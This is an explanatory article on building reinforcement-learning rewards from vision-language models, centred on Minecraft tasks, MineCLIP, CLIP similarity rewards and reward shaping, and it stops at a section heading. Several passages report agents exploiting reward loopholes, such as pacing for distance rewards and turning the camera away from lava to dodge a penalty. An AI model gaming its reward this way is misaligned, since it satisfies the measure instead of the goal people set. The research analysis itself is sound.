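# Designing rewards from vision-language model feedback for open-ended tasks in Minecraft and other embodied environments

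## Reinforcement learning, vision-language models and Minecraft

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In a board game, the reward can come from the rules, which determine who has won. A goal such as "build a shelter" has no such rule, so somebody or something has to judge how well the agent is doing. Since about 2022, researchers have tried using vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that relate images or video to text, to make this judgment. They have done much of this work in Minecraft, a video game about exploring and building in a world of blocks, and some of it on simulated robots.

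### The training loop

At each step of training, the agent receives an observation, such as the current picture on the screen. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action, such as walking forward or swinging a sword. The environment (here, the game) changes in response, and the agent receives a reward and the next observation. An episode is a run of steps from a fresh start to an end point.

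Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that an agent gets a reward of 1 when it fills a bucket with milk and 0 at every other step. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calculates that such a final reward is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. The quicker route to the cow therefore has the higher return, and training favours it. Discounting also limits the influence of distant rewards. A reward of 1 that is 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01 now.

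The milk reward is sparse, meaning the agent gets it only when it succeeds. An untrained agent acts more or less at random and may never fill the bucket, and as long as every reward is zero, it has no basis for preferring one action to another. A dense reward gives the agent feedback at most or all steps, for example a small reward for each move towards the cow. Adding these intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping. VLMs are attractive as a source of dense reward because they can score any frame, including frames from long before the agent first succeeds.

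Work in this field often updates the policy with one of two standard algorithms, PPO or SAC. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between gathering fresh experience and improving the policy on it, and clips its objective to discourage large changes in any one round. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proposed SAC, which stores past experience for reuse and trains the policy to earn reward while acting as randomly as possible, which helps it explore. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several VLM rewards on ten tasks, using PPO for the four in Minecraft and SAC for the six control and robot tasks. Both algorithms train the policy to increase whatever reward they are given and have no other information about the goal, so mistakes in the reward carry over into what the agent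 learns.

The agent usually sees only part of its world. Murphy gives the example of a maze, where the same view of a door could come from many places, each of which may call for a different action. In Minecraft, a cow may be standing behind the agent, out of view. A common remedy is to feed the policy several recent frames at once, and Chen and colleagues used four. A VLM that judges the same screen is missing the same information as the agent. It may also need more than one frame, because, as Murphy points out, a single state can be too little to tell whether an agent has met a goal like shearing a sheep for its wool.

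The Minecraft simulator holds exact facts about the world that the agent cannot read off the screen, such as the distance to the nearest cow. Researchers call these facts privileged state, and hand-written dense rewards for Minecraft tend to depend on them. A reward that a VLM computes from images alone could in principle work where no simulator exists.

### Two kinds of vision-language model

A contrastive VLM scores how well an image and a text match. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

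Training starts from a large collection of images and texts that belong together. The training procedure takes a batch of these pairs and adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of each matching pair move closer together, while those of mismatched pairs (the picture from one, the text from another) move apart. After enough pairs, the text "a cow in a field" lands near pictures of cows in fields, including pictures that were not in the collection. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

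similarity = (image embedding · text embedding) ÷ (length of image embedding × length of text embedding)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The similarity is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The same method works for video. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied it to 640,000 short clips of Minecraft play and the words spoken over them, and called the resulting model MineCLIP.

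A generative VLM, such as Gemini or the GPT models that accept images, takes one or more images and a written prompt and responds in text. Chen and colleagues gave such models two screenshots and a description of the task, then asked, "Is the goal better achieved in Image 1 or Image 2?" The model was instructed to reply with 1 or 2, or with 0 if it was unsure or detected no difference. A longer version of the prompt had the model describe each image before comparing them. The main advantage of generative VLMs is that researchers can change the question by rewriting a sentence. The drawback is that the text response still has to be converted into a reward.

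Generative models are also slower than CLIP. Chen and colleagues timed single queries on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. CLIP took 0.03 seconds, while six generative models from 2024 and 2025, all small enough to fit on the card, took between 0.20 and 10.36 seconds. At those speeds, querying once per step for a million training steps would take about eight hours with CLIP, more than two days with the fastest generative model, and about four months with the slowest. Many researchers therefore query a generative VLM on only a sample of observations and train a small network, called a reward model, to reproduce its judgements with less computation.

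### Minecraft and the MineDojo tasks

Minecraft generates a new three-dimensional landscape for each world. Players mine materials, craft tools, keep animals, fight monsters and build. The game has a final boss, the Ender dragon, but many players ignore it. Fan and colleagues considered Minecraft well suited to research on open-ended tasks because it sets no particular reward to maximise and no storyline to follow, so players have to choose their own goals. The game is also practical for this research because players have put a vast amount of commentary online. The same team collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, about 33 years of footage. Such videos can teach a VLM what activities in the game look like and what people call them.

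Minecraft is hard for an agent because the agent can't see anything outside its current first-person view, and because many goals require a long chain of steps that each depend on earlier ones. Players have to work up through levels of tools, from wood to stone, iron and diamond. Fan and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write a guide to crafting a gold pickaxe. The guide had nine steps: find trees, gather wood, find stone, mine it, find iron, mine it, find gold, mine it, craft the pickaxe. Defeating the Ender dragon can take a human player many days, and Fan and colleagues estimate that it would take an agent hundreds of thousands of steps.

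MineDojo, which the same team released in 2022, combines a simulator built on the real game with a large suite of tasks. At each step the agent chooses one movement or camera action and can also choose one other action, such as attacking, using the item in its hand, crafting or placing a block. The simulator can provide the agent's inventory, health, position and immediate surroundings as well as the screen image. Researchers can set the terrain, weather and starting inventory, and make particular creatures appear.

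The suite has 1,581 programmatic tasks, whose success the simulator can check, and 1,560 creative tasks, for which no simple check exists. The two kinds of definition contain the following parts:

| Part of the definition | Programmatic tasks | Creative tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in English | Yes | Yes |
| Written guidance (hints, recipes) | Yes | Yes |
| Starting conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Success function | Yes | No |
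| Dense reward function | For a small subset | No |

The success function takes the current state of the world and returns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so on its own it gives a sparse reward. Fan and colleagues wrote dense reward functions for only a few tasks because crafting them carefully by hand takes so much effort.

Programmatic tasks fall into four families: survival, harvesting materials, making increasingly advanced tools, and combat. The team generated them from templates, and their difficulty depends heavily on the starting conditions. Collecting wool is fairly easy for an agent that starts with shears in its inventory and a sheep nearby, but much harder for one that must first make the shears and then find a sheep.

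The creative tasks include "build a haunted house with zombie inside" and "race by riding a pig". The team wrote 216 of them, drew 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated the other 302 with GPT-3. Almost half of the suite therefore consists of tasks whose goals are described in words, with no code to check whether an agent has reached them.

### The four common test tasks

Most comparisons of VLM rewards in Minecraft rest on four tasks, and all four are programmatic. This may seem odd for a method whose purpose is to help where code cannot. But a researcher who wants to know whether a VLM reward works needs a measure of success that does not depend on the VLM, and programmatic tasks have one. Chen and colleagues set the four up as follows:

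| Task | Starting equipment | Creature nearby | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | Empty bucket | Cow | Agent has collected milk |
| Shear a sheep | Shears | Sheep | Agent has collected wool |
| Hunt a cow | Diamond sword | Cow, which runs away | Cow is dead |
| Combat a spider | Diamond sword, shield, full diamond armour | Spider | Spider is dead |

Each episode lasts at most 500 steps, and the agent receives only first-person images. Every episode takes place in sunflower plains in the same world, but the agent starts from a random spot.

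In the 2022 version of the three animal tasks, Fan and colleagues surrounded the agent with cows, sheep and pigs as distractors, and the agent failed if it did not act on the animal named in the prompt. Their agents also received compass readings, coordinates and the types of the surrounding blocks, and a single agent had to learn a group of tasks. Success rates from 2022 and 2026 are therefore not directly comparable, even when the task names are the same.

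An agent with only a sparse reward can fail even at these tasks. When Fan and colleagues rewarded agents only for success, the agents never milked a cow or sheared a sheep in testing, and they killed a cow in 0.3% of episodes. They killed a spider in 48%, perhaps because spiders are hostile and approach the agent.

Chen and colleagues describe their Minecraft tasks as long-horizon. The tasks are long compared with balancing a pole on a cart, but short by the standards of the game. The agent already holds the right tool and the creature is close, so the agent only has to turn, approach and use the tool, with some chasing if the cow runs away. It does not have to craft anything. Chen and colleagues also give "Build a shelter" as an example of a goal people would like to set, and that task requires far more. The agent would have to gather materials, pick a site and place many blocks in a sensible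 arrangement, and for much of that time the screen would show little that looks like a shelter.

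## Finding out whether a goal can be written as code

Some Minecraft goals are easy to turn into a reward. MineRL's *General Information* describes the Treechop task, in which the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe, earns 1 for each log it collects and finishes when it has 64. (MineRL is the older research platform on which Fan and colleagues built MineDojo.) The log count measures the goal directly and gives the agent regular feedback on its progress, so a VLM would only add computation and errors. It therefore makes sense to check how much of a goal ordinary code can capture before using a VLM. "Build a shelter" is a useful goal to check because it presents all the main difficulties of writing a reward.

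### Goals without an agreed test of success

The words "build a shelter" do not settle what counts as a shelter. Here are some formulas that a programmer might try, and the problem with each:

| Attempted reward | Problem |
|---|---|
| 1 for each block the agent places | The agent can lay a line of blocks across a field, or place and break the same block again and again |
| 1 when solid blocks enclose the agent | The agent can dig a hole two blocks deep and cover the top |
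| The same, but only above ground and with room to walk | The agent can plug the entrance to a cave in a hillside |
| 1 for being alive at sunrise | The agent can spend the night on top of a tall pillar |
| The share of blocks that match a blueprint | Good shelters with a different design score badly |

The programmer can patch each formula, but the patches cause new problems. Requiring the agent to have placed every wall rules out the cave, but also a sensible hut that uses a cliff as its back wall. The covered hole is harder because people would disagree about whether it counts as a shelter. It keeps monsters out, and players often dig one on their first night, but someone who asked the agent to build a shelter might not accept it. Better programming can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what people want.

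Even goals that sound exact involve some choices. Chen and colleagues count a rope as straight when the distance between its ends is more than 95% of its length. In another of their tasks, the agent must move a glass of water to a target, and it succeeds when a score combining spillage and distance is above −0.36. Moving either threshold slightly would make little difference to what the agent learns, but changing the definition of a shelter could change the whole building.

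A goal can also be clear and still have no practical check. Fan and colleagues classed "find an ocean" as a creative task. The simulator has no list of where the oceans are in a randomly generated world. A program could scan the world piece by piece to find one, but the team judged that this would take far too much computation. Other Minecraft benchmarks, such as BASALT, rely on human judges for open-ended tasks.

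### Success too rare to learn from

A programmer could avoid the argument by choosing a definition, such as a sealed room, three blocks by three and two blocks high inside, whose walls and roof the agent has placed. Code can check this, but an untrained agent would almost never build such a room by accident. The walls take 24 blocks and the roof 9. Even with a generous one in ten chance of placing each block correctly, the agent would complete the room about once in 10³³ attempts.

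Much easier tasks have the same problem. Fan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both trained agents on a sparse reward and, separately, on a hand-written dense reward. Their success rates on the four common test tasks were:

| Task | Sparse, 2022 | Dense, 2022 | Sparse, 2026 | Dense, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 0% | 62.8% | 37% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 0% | 52.3% | 47% | 67% |
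| Hunt a cow | 0.3% | 48.3% | 15% | 58% |
| Combat a spider | 47.8% | 87.5% | 84% | 99% |

In 2022, Fan and colleagues' agents often succeeded at all three animal tasks when trained with the dense reward, but failed with the sparse one. Self-imitation, which means retraining an agent on its own best episodes, did not prevent these failures, presumably because the agents had almost no successes to imitate.

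However, the dense rewards were not reliable. The 62.8% for milking is an average over three training runs with a spread of 40 points. On a harder task, fighting an enderman (a monster that can teleport), agents with the dense reward won only 0.3% of the time.

The sparse reward did much better in 2026, when the set-up was easier in some ways. Chen and colleagues also reported each run's best checkpoint, tested on only five episodes, so small differences in their results mean little. The clearest gap is in hunting a cow, the one task with a fleeing target.

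### Dense rewards that need facts from the simulator

The dense rewards of Chen and colleagues show what a programmer has to write. These are seven of their ten formulas, with the weights filled in:

| Task | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Minus the size of the pole's angle from upright |
| Straighten a rope | Distance between the rope's ends, up to 1.1 times its length |
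| Move a glass of water | −10 × share of water spilled − distance to the target |
| Open a drawer | 5 × how well the gripper surrounds the handle + 5 × how far the drawer is open |
| Milk a cow | 0.1 × reduction in distance to the cow + 10 on collecting milk |
| Hunt a cow | 1 for a valid attack + 0.1 × reduction in distance to the cow + 10 on killing it |
| Combat a spider | 1 for a valid attack + 10 on killing it |

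The formulas are short because the simulator supplies the difficult parts, such as the pole's angle, the number of water particles outside the glass and the distance to the cow. Fan and colleagues measured the route to the animal with a simulated laser scanner that the agent itself could not use. Someone training only on video of the game would first have to build a system to estimate these quantities from the images.

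The programmer also has to choose the weights. In 2022, Fan and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for each block of progress towards the cow and 200 for the milk, while in 2026 Chen and colleagues gave 0.1 and 10. If the cow is ten blocks away, the total reward for the walk is half the reward for the milk in the 2022 version and a tenth of it in the 2026 version. This weaker guidance may be one reason the dense reward barely beat the sparse one at milking in 2026.

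Even full access to the simulator would not be enough to write the shelter goal as code. The simulator stores the type and position of every block, but not whether a block belongs to an unfinished wall. A formula that rewards "wall blocks in the right place" needs a floor plan, which brings back the problem with the blueprint.

### Earning reward by pacing

Small details in a dense reward can matter a great deal. The distance term in the animal tasks is

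0.1 × max(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, 0)

where dₜ is a distance to the animal at step t. Because of the "max", the agent gains when this distance falls and loses nothing when it rises. Whether that is safe depends on which distance d is.

Suppose it is the current distance. An agent that alternates between stepping one block forward and one block back for a 500-step episode then earns 250 × 0.1 = 25 from its 250 forward steps, more than the 10 it would earn for collecting the milk. In practice a walking agent covers only about 0.2 blocks per step, which reduces the total to 5. But an agent that has not yet discovered how to milk a cow can still get stuck pacing, because walking ten blocks to the cow and stopping there earns only 1.

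Now suppose d is the smallest distance the agent has reached so far in the episode. Stepping back leaves d unchanged, and stepping forward again earns nothing until the agent gets closer than d. The total reward for approaching the cow can't exceed 0.1 times the starting distance, however the agent moves.

Fan and colleagues state that they used the smallest distance so far. When an agent hunting a cow lands a hit, they reset this minimum so that the agent can earn reward for chasing the cow again. Chen and colleagues use the same form of formula but define d as the "shortest agent-to-animal distance at time t", which could mean either the smallest distance so far or the current distance. The smallest distance so far seems more likely, since MineDojo's public code includes the 2022 dense rewards for these tasks. Anyone who rebuilds the reward from the 2026 description alone could easily choose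 the current distance and create the trap.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

There is a general way to add guidance without making loops profitable. The programmer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for states nearer the goal. One choice is Φ(s) = −0.1 × the current distance to the cow in blocks. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

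F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short version of the argument. Take an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the discounted bonuses:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times multiplied by γ, so it cancels. The same happens to every other state between the start and the end, which leaves

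γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a long episode γᵀ is close to zero, so if the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so the bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this preserves the order of all policies, including which one is best.

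Suppose that in the cow example γ is 0.99 and the agent starts ten blocks away, where its potential is −1. A step of 0.2 blocks towards the cow gives a bonus of about 0.03, standing still gives 0.01, and a step away gives about −0.01, so the bonus immediately favours the best move. Over a long episode, though, the discounted bonuses add up to 1 whether the agent walks to the cow, stands still or paces, so only the reward for the milk makes one policy better than another.

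Under this scheme, single steps around a loop can earn a positive bonus, as standing still does here, but the agent can't raise its total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point to correct the claim, which people sometimes make, that a loop earns no bonus at all.

Clipping the negative bonuses to zero breaks the guarantee. An agent that paces between 10 and 9.8 blocks from the cow now keeps the 0.03 for each step forward and no longer loses anything for each step back. Its bonuses add up to about 1.5, while those of an agent that walks straight to the cow still add up to 1. Pacing could now be the best policy overall, depending on how large the success reward is.

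*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee also requires the potential to be zero in every state that ends an episode. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where and when the agent finished, and therefore on its policy. The paper also notes that learning speed depends on the choice of potential. A poor potential leaves the best policy unchanged but may not help the agent find it.

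*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the potential can also depend on the agent's history. It could therefore use the smallest distance so far. The animal rewards come close to this form but leave out γ, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. The cap on the total still stops the agent from gaining extra reward by moving back and forth.

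Rewards that are not already potential-based are harder to add without changing the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any reward into a potential-based one, and a 2022 paper showing that the conversion can still change the best policy. The 2022 paper proposed shrinking the extra reward to zero by the end of training. This could also work for a VLM's score, provided that the task has a trustworthy success reward that remains once the score is gone. Potential-based shaping also needs such a reward, because it preserves the best policy for the original reward, and a task like "build a shelter" has no original reward.

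### Goals with no clear order of progress

A potential also requires the programmer to rank unfinished states. For milking a cow, distance to the cow gives a natural ranking. Minecraft's tool tiers also give one, so a programmer can reward the agent for each tool in turn.

Half-built shelters have no such order. One agent may have finished two walls, another may have laid a complete ring one block high, and a third may have placed nothing but collected enough wood for the whole hut. It is hard to say which is closest to finishing. A reward for placed blocks favours the first two and discourages gathering wood, which the agent has to do first. It also penalises knocking down a badly placed wall, even if that is the right thing to do. Cyclic tasks, such as running laps, are harder still, because no fixed ranking of positions fits them.

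### Language models that write the reward code

Much of the work of writing rewards consists of finding loopholes and closing them. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Auto MC-Reward* (2024), handed this work to the language model GPT-4, which they used in three roles:

- The designer receives a description of the task and writes a reward function in Python.
- The critic checks the code for errors and can send it back to the designer up to three times.
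- The trajectory analyser looks at ten failed episodes after an agent has trained on the reward, normally only the last 32 steps of each, and suggests causes and improvements. The designer then revises the code, and training starts again.

The designer decides only whether each part of the reward is positive, negative or zero. The sparse part, for reaching the goal or for disasters such as dying, is always worth 1, 0 or −1, and the dense part 0.1, 0 or −0.1. GPT-4 therefore doesn't have to tune weights. It also means the dense reward is generally not potential-based, so loopholes remain possible.

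The agent found several loopholes in its reward while searching for diamonds underground. The first version rewarded it for moving, so it walked back and forth on the spot. The designer then rewarded it for visiting new places instead. The agent kept dying in lava, so the designer added a penalty for having lava in view, and the agent looked up or down until the lava was off the screen. After the designer restricted the camera angle, the agent learned to turn left or right, away from the lava, and continue searching.

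Li and colleagues compared the final rewards with several alternatives. All the agents trained by reinforcement learning started from a model that had learned to imitate recorded play. The success rates were:

| Training | Find diamond ore | Reach a tree | Reach a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Sparse reward | 0.5% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
| MineCLIP reward | 40.5% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
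| Auto MC-Reward | 45.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

With the sparse reward, agents searching for diamonds often got stuck looking upwards, unable to break the rock around them, and moved only 17 blocks on average. The rewards GPT-4 wrote did best on all three tasks. On the full task of obtaining a diamond, which begins on the surface with collecting wood, they raised the success rate from 28.8% to 36.5% in a forest and from 0% to 28.1% on plains, where trees are scarce.

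The revisions mattered more than the first draft. With the designer alone, agents found diamond ore in 35.1% of episodes, a lower rate than the imitation model they started from. Adding the critic, which caught mistakes such as a penalty for "magma" when the game's code uses "lava", raised this to 40.5%. Adding the analyser without the critic raised it to 43.1%. The full system reached 45.2%, but Li and colleagues give no spread between training runs, so the last two points of improvement could be chance.

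The method still relies on privileged state. The trained agent plays from the screen image and its coordinates, but the reward code also reads the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, the agent's health and changes in its inventory. GPT-4 writes the code, but the code still needs this data from the simulator. People also still have to define the goal. If the task were to build a shelter, GPT-4 could write a check for a sealed room in seconds, but somebody would have to decide whether a sealed room is the kind of shelter they want.

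Eureka and Text2Reward also use language models to write reward code, mainly for robots. Li and colleagues point out that both need the environment's complete code or a full description of it. *Code as Reward* (2024) proposes having a VLM write the code, so that the model doesn't have to be queried frequently during training.

### A test for whether code is enough

A researcher can find out fairly cheaply whether a goal needs a VLM:

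1. Collect examples of possible outcomes, including awkward ones such as the covered hole, and ask the people who set the goal which ones count as success. If they can't agree, they need to narrow the goal or leave the decision to a judge.
2. Write a success check and run it on the examples. It should give the right answers and be cheap enough to run throughout training.
3. Train an agent on the success check alone. If it learns the task, there is no need for anything more.
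4. If it does not, look for a number that rises as the agent nears the goal and that the available data can provide. Add it as a potential-based bonus, without clipping.
5. Watch some episodes and compare the total reward with the success rate. If the reward keeps rising while the success rate stays flat, the agent has probably found a loophole.

Treechop needs only the first three steps. Milking a cow may also need the distance bonus, so code is enough with access to the simulator but not with only the screen image. Finding an ocean fails at the second step because the check requires too many resources. "Build a shelter" fails at the first step, unless the person who set the goal accepts something like the sealed room. Code can then check the result, but the agent still needs guidance through dozens of block placements, and the programmer has to find a way to measure progress on a half-built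 room.

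## Rewarding the match between what the agent sees and a text goal

When code cannot measure progress on a half-built room, the simplest alternative is to compare the agent's view with a sentence describing the finished room. A contrastive VLM such as CLIP can do this at every step, and the agent receives the cosine similarity between the image and the goal text as its reward.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning methods, describes this as a general method that also works when the goal is a picture. If the task already has a reward, researchers often add the VLM reward to it. *MARVL* (2026) gives the common form as r = r_task + ρ × r_VLM, where the programmer chooses the weight ρ. The added term is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best.

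Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but CLIP's scores for images and texts cover only part of that range. *ReCAST* (2026), which uses such scores to train image generators, notes that CLIP-style encoders put images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, so the similarities fall in a narrow positive band. A frame that fits the goal might score 0.28 and one that does not might score 0.24. The agent has to learn from the difference of 0.04, while the other 0.24 in effect rewards it for every step the episode lasts, whether or not the frame fits the goal.

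### Humanoid poses from one sentence

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) tested the cosine reward with CLIP models that had no extra training for the task. They began with balancing a pole on a cart. The standard version ends the episode when the pole falls, so even a constant positive reward teaches the agent to keep the pole up. The researchers removed this early ending to rule that out. CLIP's score was highest when the pole was upright, and the agents learned to balance it.

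Their main experiment used a simulated humanoid robot and eight poses, most of which have no ready-made reward formula. The goal texts were short, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the team kept the first wording they tried for each pose.

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Side splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
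| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

One of the researchers watched 100 episodes for each pose and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of its 100 steps. The episodes came from the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, so the table shows what the method can achieve but gives little evidence of how reliably it does so. Rocamonde and colleagues warn on their project page that figures based on human labels could be misleading, and they publish videos so readers can judge for themselves.

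A robot with its arms crossed or its hands on its hips looks much like one that is just standing, and the team suspects that these tasks failed because CLIP could not tell the poses apart. Standing on one leg also failed, but it may be impossible in this simulator because the robot has round feet.

A pose suits this kind of reward because the agent is supposed to reach it and stay there. Movement is harder. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, point out that some single frame of a running robot matches the word "running" best, so the agent earns most by returning to that one pose over and over, when running requires it to alternate its legs. They added CLIP scores to the ordinary task reward on nine humanoid tasks. Six of the results, as average returns out of a possible 1,000, were:

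| Task | Task reward alone | With CLIP score added |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 648 | 15 |
| Climb stairs | 283 | 45 |
| Slide | 515 | 163 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 |
| Balance (simple) | 257 | 654 |
| Sit (simple) | 822 | 294 |

The score hurt performance on three of the four moving tasks and made little difference to the fourth, walking. It helped with standing and both balancing tasks but not with either sitting task, so the distinction between poses and movements does not fully explain the results. Luo and colleagues also used a smaller CLIP model than the one used to train the robot to kneel, which may explain some of the drop in performance.

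### Correcting for a baseline description

Much of what CLIP detects in a picture of a kneeling robot, such as the robot itself, the floor and the lighting, is unrelated to kneeling but still affects the score. To correct for this, Rocamonde and colleagues proposed using a second text, the baseline, that describes the scene without the goal. For the kneeling task, the baseline was "a humanoid robot".

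Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal text, the baseline text and the current image, each scaled to length 1. Draw a straight line through b and g. Movement along this line corresponds to the change from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". The correction moves s towards its nearest point on the line, called its projection, and then measures how far the result is from g:

R = 1 − ½ × ‖α × projection of s + (1 − α) × s − g‖²

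The number α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine similarity. At α = 1 the reward depends only on the image's position along the line, which is determined by its match with the goal minus its match with the baseline.

Suppose a dimly lit kneeling robot scores 0.29 for the goal and 0.26 for the baseline, while a brightly lit standing robot scores 0.30 and 0.29. The plain reward is higher for the standing robot. With the full correction, the kneeling robot scores higher because the difference between its two scores is 0.03, compared with 0.01 for the standing robot. The line between two short texts may leave out something that matters, so the team treated α as a setting to tune.

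The evidence for the correction is mixed. On the kneeling task, it brought the rewards closer to human labels, especially for smaller CLIP models. But the successes in the table above came without it, and on the three poses that had failed, a weak correction changed little and stronger ones made the results worse.

*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea for robot tasks, with a score that penalises resemblance to the picture at the start of the episode. The score ordered successive stages correctly 72% of the time when tested on frames from successful episodes at known stages of completion. In the other 28% of cases, it fell or stayed the same as the task progressed.

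### Larger models and more realistic pictures

The size of the CLIP model made a large difference. Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents to kneel using four CLIP models. The success rate was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest, which was the largest public CLIP model at the time.

The team also compared each model's rewards with human labels of which frames showed kneeling. Their measure, the EPIC distance, simplifies for such yes-or-no goals to

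D = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

where ρ is now the correlation between the reward and the labels. A perfect reward has a distance of 0, and an unrelated one about 0.71. This distance shrank steadily as the models grew, while the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest. A better score on labelled frames is a good sign, then, but it does not show whether the reward is good enough to train on.

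Realistic graphics mattered too. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the kneeling agent succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. In another test, the agent learned to drive a car up a mountain only after the team replaced the simulator's bare line drawing with a textured scene. *ARM-FM* (2025) reports a similar failure in MiniGrid, where a red triangle stands for the agent and coloured squares for doors and rooms. A CLIP reward with the baseline correction produced no progress on any of the tasks tested. Minecraft's animals are made of boxes, so an ordinary CLIP model may work poorly there too.

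### Turning scores into a yes-or-no reward

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also used CLIP models without retraining them, but paid the agent only when the model was fairly sure that the goal had been reached. Their method compares the image with the goal text and with a fixed set of other goals from the same environment. It then converts the similarities c into a probability:

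P = exp(c_goal ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(c_k ÷ τ) over all the texts k

The agent receives 1 if P is above a threshold β and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 also ends the episode.

A low temperature τ compensates for the narrow band of scores by amplifying the differences between them. Suppose the goal text scores 0.28 and three other texts score 0.24 each. With τ = 0.1, P is 0.33, only slightly better than the 0.25 chance of guessing correctly among four texts. With τ = 0.01, the same scores give 0.95. P is still relative, so an image that fits the goal text poorly can get a high probability if it fits the other texts even worse. The reward therefore depends on which alternative texts are chosen.

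Baumli and colleagues trained agents in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent has to find, lift or move objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where it has to open apps. The agents never received the true reward during training, but it rose along with the VLM reward. The true reward stayed lower because the VLM rewarded some failures. The team looked for a point at which agents start to exploit such errors, so that the true reward falls while the VLM reward keeps rising. They did not see this within their training budget, but longer training could have a different outcome.

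Across sizes from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), larger models were again better at telling successes from failures in recorded Playhouse episodes, and the agents trained with them earned more true reward. Raising the threshold β reduces false positives but also misses more real successes, and a larger model makes this trade-off less severe.

The wording of the goal also mattered. On the phone, descriptions of the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", worked better than commands such as "Open [app]". The team attributes this to CLIP's training on captions, which describe what a picture shows. Zhang and colleagues also chose descriptions of the end state over commands. Chen and colleagues list sensitivity to phrasing among the main weaknesses of similarity rewards.

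### How MineCLIP learned to match video and text

MineCLIP takes on two of these problems by training on Minecraft itself and by scoring short videos instead of single frames.

To build MineCLIP's training set, Fan and colleagues listed the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items, searched YouTube transcripts for these words, and kept 640,000 passages. They paired each passage with a clip of 8 to 16 seconds centred on a random moment within the passage. The method needs no human labelling, but the pairs are noisy because players often talk about one thing while doing another.

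The training is contrastive. For each clip i in a batch, the loss is

L_i = −log [exp(c_ii ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(c_ij ÷ τ) over all texts j in the batch]

Here c_ij is the similarity between clip i and text j. The fraction in brackets has the same form as the probability P above, so reducing the loss raises the probability the model gives to the clip's own text. The usual version adds a corresponding term for picking the right clip for each text.

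The model processes a video in three stages:

1. An image encoder turns each of 16 frames into an embedding of 512 numbers.
2. An aggregator combines the 16 embeddings into one for the whole clip.
3. The model compares this embedding with that of the text.

Fan and colleagues tested two aggregators. The averaging version averages the 16 embeddings, which is fast but discards the order of the frames, so a video played backwards gets the same score. The attention version passes the embeddings through a small transformer, a network that can use their order. Both started from OpenAI's CLIP, and the team retrained only the last two layers of its image and text encoders.

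During reinforcement learning, the model scores the agent's latest 16 frames. These probably cover much less time than the clips the model was trained on. If each agent step is one game tick (a twentieth of a second), the 16 frames cover 0.8 seconds, whereas those in each training clip were spread over at least 8 seconds.

### Making MineCLIP practical for training

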